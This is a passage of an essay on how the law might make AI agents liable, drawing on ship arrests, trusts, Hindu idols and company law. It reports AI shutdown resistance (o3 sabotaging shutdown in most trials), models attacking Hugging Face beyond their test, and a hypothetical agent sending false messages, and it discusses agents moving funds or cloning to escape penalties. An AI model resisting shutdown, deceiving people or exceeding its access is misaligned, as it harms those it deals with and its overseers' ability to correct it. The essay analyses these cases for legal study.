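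Experiments have so far shown little about where an AI itself draws these boundaries. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models act as if they care about their copies. But the dramatic wording may have changed the models' behaviour for other reasons.

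Rewards raise the same difficulty as penalties. Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. But this gives an AI a reason to accept shutdown only if the stored weights share its goals. If the goals belong to one conversation, preserving the weights doesn't advance them. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to sort themselves into units by goal if the law lets them run human-owned companies, called A-corps, so they would not ask courts to decide where one unit ends and another begins.

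### Fines that come too late

Arbel and colleagues say their claim about incentives holds only if the agent learns of the penalty while it is operating. A fine imposed two years after the copy that wrote to the buyers had shut down would come too late to change that copy's behaviour. But the copy might have behaved differently if it had expected a fine when it wrote the message. Drivers keep to speed limits without ever having had a ticket, and a language model may similarly expect penalties because its training data included a good deal of law.

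The prospect of a successor having to pay deters an agent only if the payment would set back the agent's own goals. An agent that must keep the wholesaler stocked for years has a reason to protect next year's budget, but a copy that only has to fill one order today does not. That copy is in the same position as Betty when Anna pays.

A fine could also work by prompting people to change the AI. The wholesaler might rewrite the agent's instructions after paying, or the developer might retrain the model, and later agents would then behave better. But fining the company could have the same effect without identifying the AI. Blycha and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether agents adjust their conduct after a refusal or a loss of authority. Their architecture does not depend on the answer, because it is designed to block forbidden acts before they happen.

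The models that attacked Hugging Face would have been difficult to deter with fines. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A fine would have interfered with that goal only if losing money made the test harder to pass, and the models owned nothing. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. These measures prevent the prototype from doing further harm for as long as they hold, whether or not the threat of deactivation deters any AI.

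## Ships: suing the thing that did the harm

The models that attacked Hugging Face could not have paid a fine, because they owned nothing. A ship owns nothing either, but it is valuable, and maritime courts have long let claimants sue the ship instead of its owner and collect from the ship's value. Lawyers call this an action in rem, from the Latin for "against a thing". A lawsuit against a person or company is an action in personam. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could treat an AI agent the same way as a ship if the agent has no owner or its owner cannot be found.

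### From the collision to the payout

If a freighter carelessly rams a fishing boat, the fishing boat's owner immediately acquires a maritime lien, which is a claim on the freighter itself. The lien needs no registration and stays with the freighter even if someone buys it at full price without knowing about the collision. *Bring the vessel to court* (Corcione, 2013) explains that only a limited set of claims create a lien. The main ones are collision damage, salvage and the crew's wages. A claimant who waits too long can lose the lien.

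When the freighter enters a suitable port, the claimant asks the court there for a warrant, and a court officer arrests the ship, which may not leave. An idle ship loses money every day, so the owner usually comes to court quickly and offers security, often a written promise from the ship's insurer to pay any judgment. The court then releases the ship. But appearing in court also makes the owner a defendant personally, so if the judgment exceeds the security, the claimant can seek the rest from the owner's other property.

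If the owner doesn't appear in court, the case continues anyway. An English judge remarked in 1881 that a claimant could win judgment against a ship "without a single person being named from the beginning to end". The court sells the ship, and the buyer takes it free of every earlier claim, because those claims now attach to the sale money. The court pays them in order of rank. In England, the costs of the arrest and sale come first, followed roughly by maritime liens, mortgages and then all other claims. A bank with a mortgage can join the case to protect its share. Once the money runs out, the remaining claimants get nothing more from the ship.

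The procedure is most useful when the owner is abroad, because a claimant may struggle to get permission to sue a foreign company in their own country and may find nothing to collect even after winning. In a 1992 case before the Supreme Court of India, the argument for arresting a foreign ship was that its owner was out of reach and the ship would soon leave. Leibo and colleagues add that an owner may hide behind a chain of shell companies.

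Countries such as France have no action in rem. Their courts can arrest a ship as the owner's property to secure a claim against the owner, even if the debt is unrelated to shipping.

### Whether the ship is the wrongdoer

American courts have often reasoned as if the ship itself had done wrong, an approach known as the personification theory. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844). The brig left New York in 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, but its captain, Joseph Nunez, began firing at passing ships on odd pretexts. His men took sweetmeats, a dog and twenty dollars from a Portuguese vessel. The US Navy seized the brig in Brazil. The government admitted that the owners had neither planned nor authorised any of this, but the court still upheld the forfeiture of their ship under a law against piracy.

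Justice Joseph Story explained that the law treats the vessel as the offender "from the necessity of the case", because nothing else would suppress such wrongs or ensure compensation for victims. He quoted an earlier judge, John Marshall, who conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but thought a ship was different because its crew animates it and its master guides the crew. The court returned the cargo, although it belonged to the same innocent owners, because the statute mentioned only the vessel and international law usually exempted cargo unless its owner had taken part.

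In *The China* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and held a ship liable for the fault of a local pilot whom New York law had obliged the captain to take on board. The China, a British steamship, was leaving New York in 1863 when it ran into the brig Kentucky and sank it. The pilot was entirely at fault. The owners argued that nobody should answer for a helper the state has forced on them, a principle English courts accepted. The Supreme Court reasoned that the lien on the ship came from maritime law and did not depend on whether the pilot was the owners' servant. A pilot could rarely pay for a sunken ship, so a remedy against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion".

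Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, thought such practical reasons explained why the rule had survived but not where it came from. In *The Common Law* (1881) he traced it to a much older habit of taking revenge on things. Ancient laws made owners hand over an animal that had hurt someone, and until 1846 the English Crown could claim an object that had caused a death.

English judges came to prefer the procedural theory, which treats arresting a ship as a way to bring its owner to court. The House of Lords took this theory furthest in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*. In 1987 a fire broke out on the Indian Grace while it was carrying munitions from Sweden to India, and some shells went overboard. India sued the shipowner in an Indian court over the missing shells and won about 7,200 pounds. It also brought an action in rem in England for about 2.6 million pounds over damage to the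 whole consignment, according to CaseMine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*. A British statute forbids a second lawsuit between the same parties over the same claim. India argued that the parties were different because it had sued a company in India and a ship in England.

The House of Lords disagreed, and India lost the larger claim. Lord Steyn said the idea of a ship as defendant had helped the admiralty courts build up their powers, but that the law could now take it down like scaffolding. In his view, the owner is the defendant from the moment the claimant serves the writ. In *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa* (2024), which concerned a claim against 2,364 bars of silver from a wreck, the UK Supreme Court quoted an older judgment in which Lord Wilberforce said that "in rem" merely describes procedural advantages in serving papers, arresting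 property and enforcing judgments.

Teare, in *The Admiralty Action in Rem and the House of Lords*, objects to the procedural theory because a maritime lien binds someone who bought the ship after the accident and owes the claimant nothing. An action against that buyer cannot simply be a way of enforcing the buyer's own debt. Lord Steyn accepted that the theory did not explain this, but he set liens aside because the case did not involve one.

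Arrests of sister ships are a problem for the personification theory. In England, India arrested another ship owned by the same company as the Indian Grace, though that ship had carried none of the munitions. Corcione counts such arrests against the procedural theory, but they seem easier to explain as a way to put pressure on an owner than as a claim against a guilty ship. The United States is now almost alone in keeping the personification theory.

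### The value of the ship as a ceiling

In medieval maritime law, according to *The China*, an owner risked only the ship and could settle with creditors by abandoning it to them. Shipowners still benefit from a version of this rule. An American statute of 1851 limits an owner's liability for an accident to the value of the ship plus the freight it was earning, unless the owner had "privity or knowledge" of the fault. The ship is valued after the accident, so the limit may be almost nothing if it sinks. Most other shipping countries calculate the limit from the ship's size.

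In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and hit Baltimore's Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers. Investigators traced the blackout to one loose wire. Within days the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. Maryland and the workers' families objected that a manager is not an owner and has no right to the limit. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Reaches Settlement With Ship Owner, Operator Over Bridge Collapse* (2026) reports that the judge let both companies argue for the limit at trial.

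A new bridge may cost between 4.3 and 5.2 billion dollars, according to the ABA Journal, so the limit of 43.7 million would have covered about one per cent of it. The companies settled with Maryland for 2.25 billion, according to WorkBoat's *State of Maryland reaches $2.25 billion settlement with Dali's owner, operator*. They also paid the bridge's insurer 350 million and the federal government over 100 million. If claims totalling about 2.7 billion had shared the 43.7 million in proportion to their size, each claimant would have received about 1.6 cents on the dollar.

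The companies reached these settlements before the judge had decided whether the limit applied. They agreed to pay Maryland about fifty times the limit, presumably because they feared the court would find they had known of the ship's problems. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the companies persuaded the judge to dismiss most of the economic claims that had not been settled.

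### One ship, one company

If a claimant can arrest only the ship that caused the harm, an owner with fifty ships can keep that one out of the country and carry on trading with the others. International rules agreed in 1952 therefore allowed claimants to arrest another of the owner's ships instead (sister-ship arrest), and Britain adopted this in 1956.

Shipowners could easily avoid sister-ship arrest by registering each ship to a separate company. The group still runs the ships as one fleet, but no two ships have the same registered owner. In *The Evpo Agnic* (1988), the English Court of Appeal refused to treat ships as sisters merely because their companies belonged to the same group. South Africa had adopted a different rule in 1983. Its courts can arrest an "associated ship" if the same people control the companies that own the two ships, so claimants with a choice of ports have a reason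 to wait for a ship to call at Durban or Cape Town.

Shipowners wanted claims limited to a single ship, while claimants wanted them to reach the whole fleet. Under English law, which ships a claim can reach depends on who is registered as their owner, while under South African law it depends on who controls them.

### What a court could arrest

Leibo and colleagues apply the ship analogy to their self-funding agent that outlives its owner. They suggest that if the agent caused harm, a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its core software.

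Such an agent may still have a legal owner, since a dead person's property passes to heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state. But the heirs may not know that the agent exists, and an owner hiding behind anonymous companies may be just as hard to find. The procedural theory helps little here, because it treats a suit against the ship as a way to reach its owner. The proposal needs something like the maritime lien, which binds the thing no matter who owns it.

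It also needs a test of fault. The Malek Adhel and the China were liable because a captain or a pilot had behaved badly, and Marshall's explanation depended on the crew. Nobody was controlling the ownerless agent, so a court would have to decide how a careful agent behaves, or make the agent's funds liable for any harm it causes, even if it was careful.

The hardest part is finding something worth arresting. A ship is a single object worth millions, and it must enter ports to earn money, where officials can detain it. If a court officer seizes a server with a copy of the agent's model on it, the agent can continue on another server. Arresting every copy would be like detaining every ship built to the same plans. An open model would also raise nothing at auction, because anyone can download it free. The weights of a closed model might fetch billions, but they belong to a developer whom claimants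 can find without maritime law.

The agent's memory and scaffold are more specific to it, but they are easy to copy, and few buyers would want another firm's order notes.

Money is a better target, because an agent that has lost it cannot restore it from a backup. A bank will freeze an account if a court orders it to. A cryptocurrency wallet is harder to seize, because whoever has the key controls the coins, and an agent that holds the only key may not give it up. The company that issues a digital currency can sometimes freeze it. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases directly against cryptocurrency, as in *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*.

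A court can also seize computing power that the agent has reserved. The cloud provider can switch it off and may be able to resell the remaining hours to compensate the victims. This would stop an agent with no other funds, but one with money elsewhere could rent servers from another provider.

Speed is another difficulty, because an agent can empty its account in seconds, while a ship needs days to leave a country's waters. A lien that followed the money would reach some of these transfers, but it would also reach payments that shops had accepted in good faith, which the law generally protects. A ship's buyer can ask about old claims, but a shop cannot do so for every payment. A deposit that the agent cannot withdraw would be safer. Leibo and colleagues propose something similar, based on the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business. That fund also capped the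 owner's liability, much as a ship's value caps its owner's.

An agent may also hold money for other people, such as customers who have paid in advance. The Malek Adhel is a useful precedent for sparing that money. The court spared the ship's cargo even though it belonged to the shipowners, so the case for sparing money held for others is stronger.

Leibo and colleagues offer another candidate, a registered title that gives an agent the right to do business. A court could seize the title, and companies that supply models could refuse to serve an agent without one. Those companies would then have the role that ports have for ships, though an agent running an open model on its own hardware would not need them. The agent might also clone itself and register under a new name, so the registry would have to record which agent created which. Leibo and colleagues consider making identities non-transferable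 to stop agents from shedding a bad reputation. But then a court could not auction the title, so seizing it would punish the agent without paying its victims.

### Arresting a purchasing agent

The supplier that lost 400,000 euros could not arrest the instance that sent the false messages, because that instance has shut down. The model belongs to the developer, so the supplier could arrest only whatever money the purchasing agents control.

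Suppose the wholesaler has given each of its 200 copies an account holding 2,000 euros. If the law treated every copy as a separate ship, the supplier could arrest one account and collect 2,000 euros. A sister-ship rule would let it arrest the other 199 as well, because the wholesaler owns them all, and the 200 accounts together hold the 400,000 euros the supplier lost. The wholesaler could defeat that rule by registering each copy to its own company. The supplier would then need a rule like South Africa's, which is based on who controls the companies.

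The wholesaler could not buy stock with its accounts frozen, so it would probably come to court and offer security. The supplier would then have the same defendant it can sue today. It would also have a guarantee of payment, but courts in many countries can already freeze a defendant's money before judgment if the money is likely to disappear. The arrest would help much more if the wholesaler were an empty company abroad, or if nobody could find out who was running the agents.

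A maritime lien would also protect the supplier if the wholesaler sold the purchasing agent, with its accounts and order history, before the trial. The lien would remain even if the buyer switched the agent to another developer's model, just as a ship's liens remain when its engine is replaced.

The supplier would be worse off if the law also copied the American limit on liability. The wholesaler could offer the 2,000 euros in one copy's account and owe nothing more, unless it had privity or knowledge of the fault. No employee knew about the message, so the supplier would have to argue that managers should have discovered the problem when they tested the agent.

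## Trusts and religious idols: property held for a purpose

A court can seize an AI agent's money only if someone has put money where the court can find it. The law has two old ways of setting property aside for something that cannot manage it. In a common-law trust, a person or company owns the property and must use it as the trust requires. In India, a Hindu idol can itself own property, which a human manages.

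### The trustee as owner

Suppose a woman transfers 100,000 pounds to a lawyer (the trustee) to hold for her grandson (the beneficiary). The bank account is in the lawyer's name, and if the bank loses the money, the lawyer sues. Nobody can sue "the trust", which is only a relationship between these people. Anyone who works for the trust contracts with the lawyer, who is traditionally personally liable for the bill and then takes the money from the fund. But the lawyer may use the fund only for the trust's purposes, and if the lawyer goes bankrupt, personal creditors cannot take it.

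Only some trusts have legal standing, though *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) lists trusts alongside a New Zealand river as things that have gained it. Since 1988 Delaware has allowed founders to create a statutory trust by filing a certificate with the state. Such a trust is effectively a company. It is a separate legal entity that can own property and appear in court in its own name, and its investors have the same protection from its debts as a company's shareholders. Many investment funds take this form.

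An ordinary trust also needs a beneficiary who can complain to a court if the trustee misbehaves. An AI cannot do that, so in England a trust for the benefit of a chatbot would probably fail. English law makes exceptions for charities, whose trustees answer to the attorney general, and for a few unusual purposes such as the care of pets and graves. Delaware and the Cayman Islands go further and allow purpose trusts, which can serve almost any lawful purpose without a beneficiary. In the Cayman Islands the founder of such a trust must appoint an "enforcer" to watch the trustee.

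Someone could therefore set up a purpose trust today to keep a particular agent running, or to compensate anyone it harms. The trustee would own the money, so the bans on AI personhood in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee probably do not prevent this.

### Money set aside for an AI

The best-known attempt concerns Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it 50,000 dollars in bitcoin, and fans later sent it cryptocurrency worth millions at its peak. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, has said he wants a separate organisation to look after its assets until the law allows an AI to own them. Whatever its form, that organisation will own the coins, and Truth Terminal could not sue if the organisation used them for another purpose.

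A trust would be more useful for Leibo and colleagues' self-funding agent once its owner has died. A trustee could keep paying for the servers, and anyone the agent harmed would have someone to contact.

A trust could also hold money for victims. If the wholesaler had put 400,000 euros in trust for anyone its purchasing agents harmed, the supplier could collect even if the wholesaler went bankrupt before the trial. If the trust held only 40,000 euros, the supplier would still need to sue the wholesaler for the rest of its losses. A less scrupulous wholesaler might instead move its own money into a trust to hide it from creditors. Courts can reverse such transfers, but someone first has to discover them and prove their purpose.

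### A family idol in Calcutta

The leading case on idols began as a quarrel between brothers. Mutty Lal Mullick, a rich man in Calcutta, set up an idol in a room of his house before he died in 1846. His adopted son Jadulal built a hall for it. In 1888 Jadulal signed a deed that gave the hall to the idol and forbade anyone to move the idol out unless the family provided another building of at least equal value. Jadulal's three sons later took year-long turns conducting the worship. The second son, Pramatha, took the idol to his own house when his turn came in 1911 and again in 1914. In 1917 his brother Pradyumna, who had since come of age, objected that this broke the deed.

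The case reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for British India, as *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925). One of the lawyers had argued in Calcutta that the family's idols were Jadulal's property, and when the judges pressed him, he agreed that Jadulal could have thrown them into the river. The Privy Council rejected this argument and held that an idol is a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued. The idol's manager, called a shebait, has powers like those of someone who manages a child's inheritance.

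Jadulal could therefore give the hall to the idol, but he could not dispose of the idol. The judges said that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected", and that the shebait expresses this will. But the shebaits were the brothers, who disagreed, and nobody independent had spoken for the idol. The Privy Council sent the case back to Calcutta and asked the court there to appoint a "disinterested next friend", someone who conducts a case for a party that cannot do so itself. It also wanted the court to hear the women of the family, who joined in the worship but could not be managers.

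Worshippers can also act as an idol's next friend if its manager fails in his duty. In 1967 the Supreme Court of India let a worshipper sue in an idol's name to recover property that the manager had wrongly transferred.

### The image or the purpose

If a flood washes the idol away, it is not obvious who owns its land. The Supreme Court of India reviewed more than a century of cases on such questions when it decided the dispute over Ayodhya, where a Hindu crowd had demolished a sixteenth-century mosque in 1992. Many Hindus believe the site is the birthplace of the god Ram. The plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits included the deity and the birthplace itself.

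All sides accepted that the deity was a legal person. The Supreme Court of India (2019) explained that this person is the pious purpose of whoever gave the property, and that the idol is the purpose in physical form. In one case it relied on, a man who died in 1890 left property for the worship of an idol of the goddess Kali that was not consecrated until 1894. Hindu law did not allow gifts to something that could not yet receive them, but the Calcutta High Court upheld this one because the recipient was the purpose.

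In another case, a river destroyed an idol and its temple. The donor's family built a new idol in the same village, but the managers refused to worship it and still kept the land. The High Court held in 1914 that the endowment had survived the flood and that the managers held the land only for the worship. Hindus routinely immerse idols in water, and if the image were the legal person, each immersion would end that person's existence.

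The Ayodhya judges also made clear that the legal person is not God. A court must be able to tell one person from another, which is impossible with a being that is everywhere. The English Court of Appeal had made a similar point in 1991, in a case about a statue of Shiva that a labourer had found in Tamil Nadu and sold. If God owned the property of every Hindu temple, a lawsuit between two temples would be one person suing itself. The same would happen if an AI model were a legal person and two customers whose agents both ran on it disputed a contract.

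A Madras judge remarked in 1904 that it made no practical difference whether the law treated the idol or the community of worshippers as the legal person. The Ayodhya judgment also treats the idol's legal personality as a practical device. Courts needed an owner for the land so that managers could not treat it as their own, and in the judges' view an idol has only the rights that this purpose justifies.

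India's Supreme Court awarded the disputed site at Ayodhya to the deity Ram but refused to make his birthplace a legal person, as Supreme Court Observer's *Ayodhya Title Dispute* records. According to The Hindu, the judges warned that personality based on faith alone could become a "Trojan horse" and extinguish the claims of people outside the faith. Creditors could similarly lose their claims if a company could make its software a legal person just by declaring it one.

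### When a copy of a book becomes a person

Sikhs regard their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a living Guru. The last human Guru, Gobind Singh, named the book as his successor, and worshippers in every gurdwara, or Sikh temple, kneel before a copy and leave offerings. Landowners in the Punjabi village of Bilaspur had given land to a family so that it would feed and shelter travellers. The family neglected the travellers and registered the land as its own. In the 1920s, after villagers complained, a revenue officer replaced the family's name in the register with that of the Guru Granth Sahib. The family's descendants went to court some forty years later and eventually argued that the entry was void because a book cannot own land.

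The High Court agreed with them. One of its concerns was that if the scripture were a legal person, every copy would be one too. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Shriomani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar vs. Shri Som Nath Dass* (2000). It held that a copy becomes a legal person only when it is installed in a gurdwara or another recognised public place, so a copy kept at home is not a legal person.

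The High Court had also thought that such a person could not exist without a manager. The Supreme Court replied that a court can always appoint one. It also rejected the view that the book and the gurdwara would be two legal persons in one building, because it regarded them as "one integrated whole".

The Supreme Court added that idols, too, are legal persons only when they stand in a public place. This is hard to reconcile with the Mullick family's idol, which was kept in a private house. The judges did not discuss the conflict, and they did not need to settle the rule for idols because the case was about a scripture.

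They also did not say whether copies in two gurdwaras are two persons. Presumably they are, because each gurdwara has its own land and offerings, and if the copies were one person, a creditor of one gurdwara could collect from all the others. But the judgment is mostly written as if there were only one Guru Granth Sahib.

### Two deities, or seventeen

Bihar limits how much farmland one holder may have and takes the surplus, so the number of legal persons can decide who keeps a great deal of land. In 1950 a religious leader signed two deeds giving land to two deities in separate temples, and a single manager later looked after both. One official counted two landholders, which left a surplus of only 5 acres out of about 80. His superior counted one, because a single committee ran everything and there was no evidence of separate accounts. A High Court judge also refused to count a second landholder,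 reasoning that the Hindu scriptures did not mention one of the deities.

In *Ram Jankijee Deities vs. State of Bihar* (1999), the Supreme Court counted two idols as separate owners. It held that a deity cannot be fake, because its status depends on people having consecrated it. It also quoted with approval an earlier ruling that each idol owns the property given to it in its own right, even if the idols share a manager.

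The Supreme Court also drew on a 1978 decision in which the Patna High Court held that four deities sharing one temple and one deed were separate legal persons. Bihar's law counts a married couple and their minor children as one landholder, so the High Court considered whether the goddess Parvati was Shiva's wife for this purpose. It concluded that even if she was, the four deities would be entitled to at least three land allowances. The court granted two because the deities had asked for only two.

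Managers cannot gain extra land allowances merely by dividing property among deities on paper. A monastery at Bodh Gaya with more than 2,000 acres claimed an allowance for each of its seventeen deities. It relied on a 1970 document in which the head of the monastery had divided the land among them, signing for himself and for the deities. An official at first found no surplus land. Later officials counted only one landholder, which left a surplus of nearly 1,900 acres.

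The Patna High Court upheld the later count in *Mahanth Dhansukh Giri vs State Of Bihar* (1984) because the original grants, some of them from Mughal emperors, were made to the monastery. The court did not decide whether the deities would have counted separately if they had owned the land. In another Bihar case, listed on the legal database Indian Kanoon, five deities claimed separate allowances, but officials found only one with a separate land record in its own name.

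If each AI agent were a legal person with its own tax allowance or cap on liability, companies would have the same reason to multiply agents, and they could do it in seconds. The Bihar courts looked at who had originally received the property, a test that would catch some abuses. If the wholesaler had set aside one fund for all its purchasing agents and split it into 200 accounts after the supplier complained, a court could ignore the split. But if the wholesaler had created 200 separate funds from the start, a court applying the test would find 200 legal persons with 2,000 euros each.

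### From scripture to software

The Guru Granth Sahib is the closest precedent for an AI model, because both can exist in any number of identical copies. India's Supreme Court recognized a copy of the text as a legal person only if people had publicly installed it for worship. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a deployment, so a legal person would come into being when a company put a model into service in a publicly recorded role. Model weights in storage would have no legal personality.

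The comparison is weaker in other respects. An installed book is one object in one building, and anyone can see which gurdwara it belongs to, whereas a deployment runs in many places at once and the company may replace its model.

If the legal person is the purpose, replacing the model matters less, because new weights would be like a new idol after a flood. The wholesaler's purchasing agent would still be the same legal person after a switch to another developer's model, as long as it kept buying stock for the wholesaler. But a purpose alone does not identify an AI very well. All 200 copies of the agent buy stock for the wholesaler, and so does any human buyer the wholesaler employs. Indian courts could tell endowments apart because each had its own donor and property. An AI would need something similar, such as its own fund or an entry in a register.

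The company that operates an AI is also a poor match for a shebait. A shebait has to use the idol's property for worship, and courts can hold him accountable. When the people who received the offerings at the temple at Dakor claimed them as their own property, the Bombay High Court held in 1888 that they had to use the offerings for the temple's purposes. But the wholesaler owns its purchasing agents and keeps whatever they earn. It would be like a shebait only if it gave up its claim to some of that money.

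A shebait can also tell a court what the idol wants, and the idol can't contradict the shebait. If an operator told a court that its agent wanted to settle a case, and the agent wrote to the judge that it did not, the idol cases would be little help in deciding which to believe.

### Whether an idol is really a person

Kurki denies that idols are legal persons, whatever courts and legislatures say. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, he argues that people can normally owe duties only to beings of ultimate value, such as humans and animals, or to groups of humans with a shared project. An idol is neither, so nobody can owe it money. In his view, what the courts call the idol's property belongs to a "legal platform", a named set of assets, debts and contracts that a person can control alongside their own. For instance, Mary controls one platform as an individual and another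 as the sole owner of Mary Inc. Similarly, the idol's platform belongs to the idol's manager, but only in their role as manager.

If Kurki is right, India has invented something like a trust rather than shown that a legislature can turn an object into a person, and idols are not a precedent for AI personality. Few of the cases would come out differently, since a manager who holds property only as manager still may not sell it and keep the proceeds. His theory works less well when an idol has no manager, or when the manager has taken the property. Kurki could answer that the court or the next friend is the administrator in the meantime.

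Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, accept that the law has created legal persons for some rivers, but deny that the person is the river, because a legislature can abolish the person and the water will still flow. On their view, the person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties that concern the river. The Ayodhya judgment likewise separates the person from the statue, but it identifies the person with a purpose. A purpose has no more ultimate value than a statue, so this would not satisfy Kurki.

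Kurki distinguishes AI from idols because an AI could do the manager's job. He imagines a foundation for preserving an old manuscript in which a single AI does all the work. The AI in this example resembles the shebait, and the manuscript resembles the idol. The AI may have no personal stake in the manuscript, but a human board member may not care about it either. As long as the AI runs the foundation, people can owe it duties in that role. If the foundation's rules require replacing the AI with a newer system every five years, the old one loses its rights when it leaves the post.

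### An idol does no harm

In these disputes, the courts were protecting property from managers and relatives, or working out how much of it the state could take. None of the cases was about an idol that had hurt someone. An idol can owe money, including income tax, as the Supreme Court held in 1969. But its debts come from the law or from what its manager does. If a manager hires a builder to repair the temple, the contract is legally the idol's.

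The law would need a rule for an AI agent's acts that no human chose, such as the purchasing agent's false messages about the supplier, and trust law does not supply one. A trustee is responsible for how the trustee runs the trust, so a supplier could claim on a fund set up merely to keep an agent running only if the trust document or a statute made the fund liable for what the agent did.

The idol cases are also poor evidence about deterrence. The Ayodhya judges quoted Bryant Smith, an American scholar who observed in 1928 that making a ship a legal person changes how its owner and other people behave, not how the ship does. Similarly, a fine on an idol would leave less money for worship, which might persuade the worshippers to find a better manager. Indian courts never had to consider whether a fine would change the idol's own behaviour, but that question does arise for an AI agent.

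An idol also cannot spend its own money, so Indian law has to protect that money only from people. The trustee of an agent's fund would have to protect it from the agent too, by holding the payment keys or approving every payment.

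## Corporations and companies run by software

Companies, unlike trusts and idols, come with a rule for harm that no manager chose. When a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer has to pay, even if every director had told the driver to slow down. A company can also own property, appear in court and outlive its founders, so many proposals for giving AI legal personality start from the company.

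### The same company with different people

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone compared a corporation to the Thames, which remains the same river although its water is always changing. A British company can replace its shareholders, directors, name and line of business and still keep its registration number. A bank that lent it money in 1990 can sue it today without having to work out whether it is the same company, because the register identifies it. The register also gives an address for court papers and the names of the directors.

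An agent entity could be identified by its entry in a register, as a company is. It would remain the same legal person for as long as the entry stood, even if the operator replaced its model, memory and instructions. But customers can't tell from a registration number whether a company still behaves as it used to. An honest firm can start cheating them after a change of owner and keep the same number.

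### Two shields around the money

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000) that the main function of company law is to separate a company's property from its owners', which they call asset partitioning. Suppose three friends own a printing company and one of them goes bankrupt. That friend's creditors can take the shares but not the printing press, and the company's paper supplier has first claim on the press. This is affirmative asset partitioning. If the company fails instead, the paper supplier cannot take the friends' houses. This is defensive asset partitioning, better known as limited liability.

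They consider the protection of the company's property more important, because the owners could not create it by contract. Each friend would need every personal creditor, present and future, to give up any claim on the press. Limited liability is easier to agree on, since the company can write it into its contracts with lenders and suppliers. But the company cannot make such an agreement in advance with a cyclist whom its van later hits. In 1991 the same two scholars proposed that shareholders pay for such harm in proportion to their shares. Until 1931, California held shareholders proportionally liable for company debts.

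A legislature could give an AI agent one of these shields without the other. If it protected only the agent's fund, people the agent harmed would be paid from that fund before the operator's other creditors, and the operator would still owe them whatever the fund didn't cover. American partnerships work roughly like this. Limited liability, the other shield, would protect the operator from the victims' claims. It is the shield that critics of legal personality for AI, such as Bryson and Chesterman, fear.

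### Whose acts count as the company's

A company can act only through others, so the law needs rules of attribution. The leading explanation of these rules comes from *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), a Privy Council appeal from New Zealand. Meridian's chief investment officer had secretly used its money to buy a large stake in another company. The law required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew of it, but Meridian's directors did not know. Lord Hoffmann held that the officer's knowledge counted as Meridian's, because otherwise companies would benefit from not watching their investment managers.

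He distinguished three ways the law attributes acts and knowledge to a company. The company's constitution makes some decisions, such as a board vote, the company's own. The ordinary law of agency and employment also attributes to the company what staff do in their jobs. Where neither fits, a court has to decide whose act or knowledge a particular statute meant to count as the company's.

Software fits none of these easily, since it is neither a director nor an employee. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a trading firm had known when its program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, which made sense because it followed fixed rules. This approach would work badly for an AI agent that invents a false story about a supplier, because no programmer had the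 supplier in mind.

Employment law also has a limit that would be hard to apply to AI. An employer is usually not liable for harm a driver causes while taking the van to visit a friend, since the driver is then acting for himself. An AI agent has no private life, so a legislature would have to decide whether its operator is liable for everything it does, even when it strays from its task.

### When courts look behind the company

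Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he owned all but six of 20,007 shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords held in 1896 that its debts were not his. Courts still follow this rule, but they sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts usually do this only if the owner ignored the separation between owner and company, for instance by mixing the company's money with their own, and respecting that separation would lead to fraud or injustice.

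In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American decisions, Robert Thompson found that courts had pierced the corporate veil in about 40 per cent of them, but never for a publicly traded company. The 40 per cent figure overstates a victim's chances, because people with hopeless claims rarely pursue them to judgment.

*Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966) shows how an owner can divide a business among several companies. A New York taxi ran over John Walkovszky, who alleged that William Carlton had spread his fleet over ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum required insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make Carlton pay, and that the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low. The court added that treating the ten companies as one business would give Walkovszky a claim on the other companies' assets but not on Carlton's. To make Carlton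 liable, he had to show that Carlton was carrying on the business in his personal capacity.

A wholesaler with 200 purchasing agents could copy Carlton's arrangement. Under the veil-piercing rules, it would be best protected if it kept careful accounts for each company, which is easy for software.

### What American courts have asked of artificial persons

Nadia Banteka, a law professor, studied what American courts require before they treat an artificial entity as a person. She examined decisions from 1809 onwards and counted how often judges cited each condition. Legal scholars who write about AI tend to propose autonomy, intelligence and awareness as conditions. Banteka found that judges relied on different conditions in different cases, and that some reasoned in a circle, giving an entity rights because it was a legal person without explaining what made it one.

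Courts have also drawn on competing theories of the corporation. If a corporation is a useful legal fiction, the law could create another for AI. If it is shorthand for its members, an AI cannot qualify as a legal person in the same way, because it has no members. On a third theory, the law merely recognises organisations that already exist and act, which leaves more room for recognising an autonomous agent.

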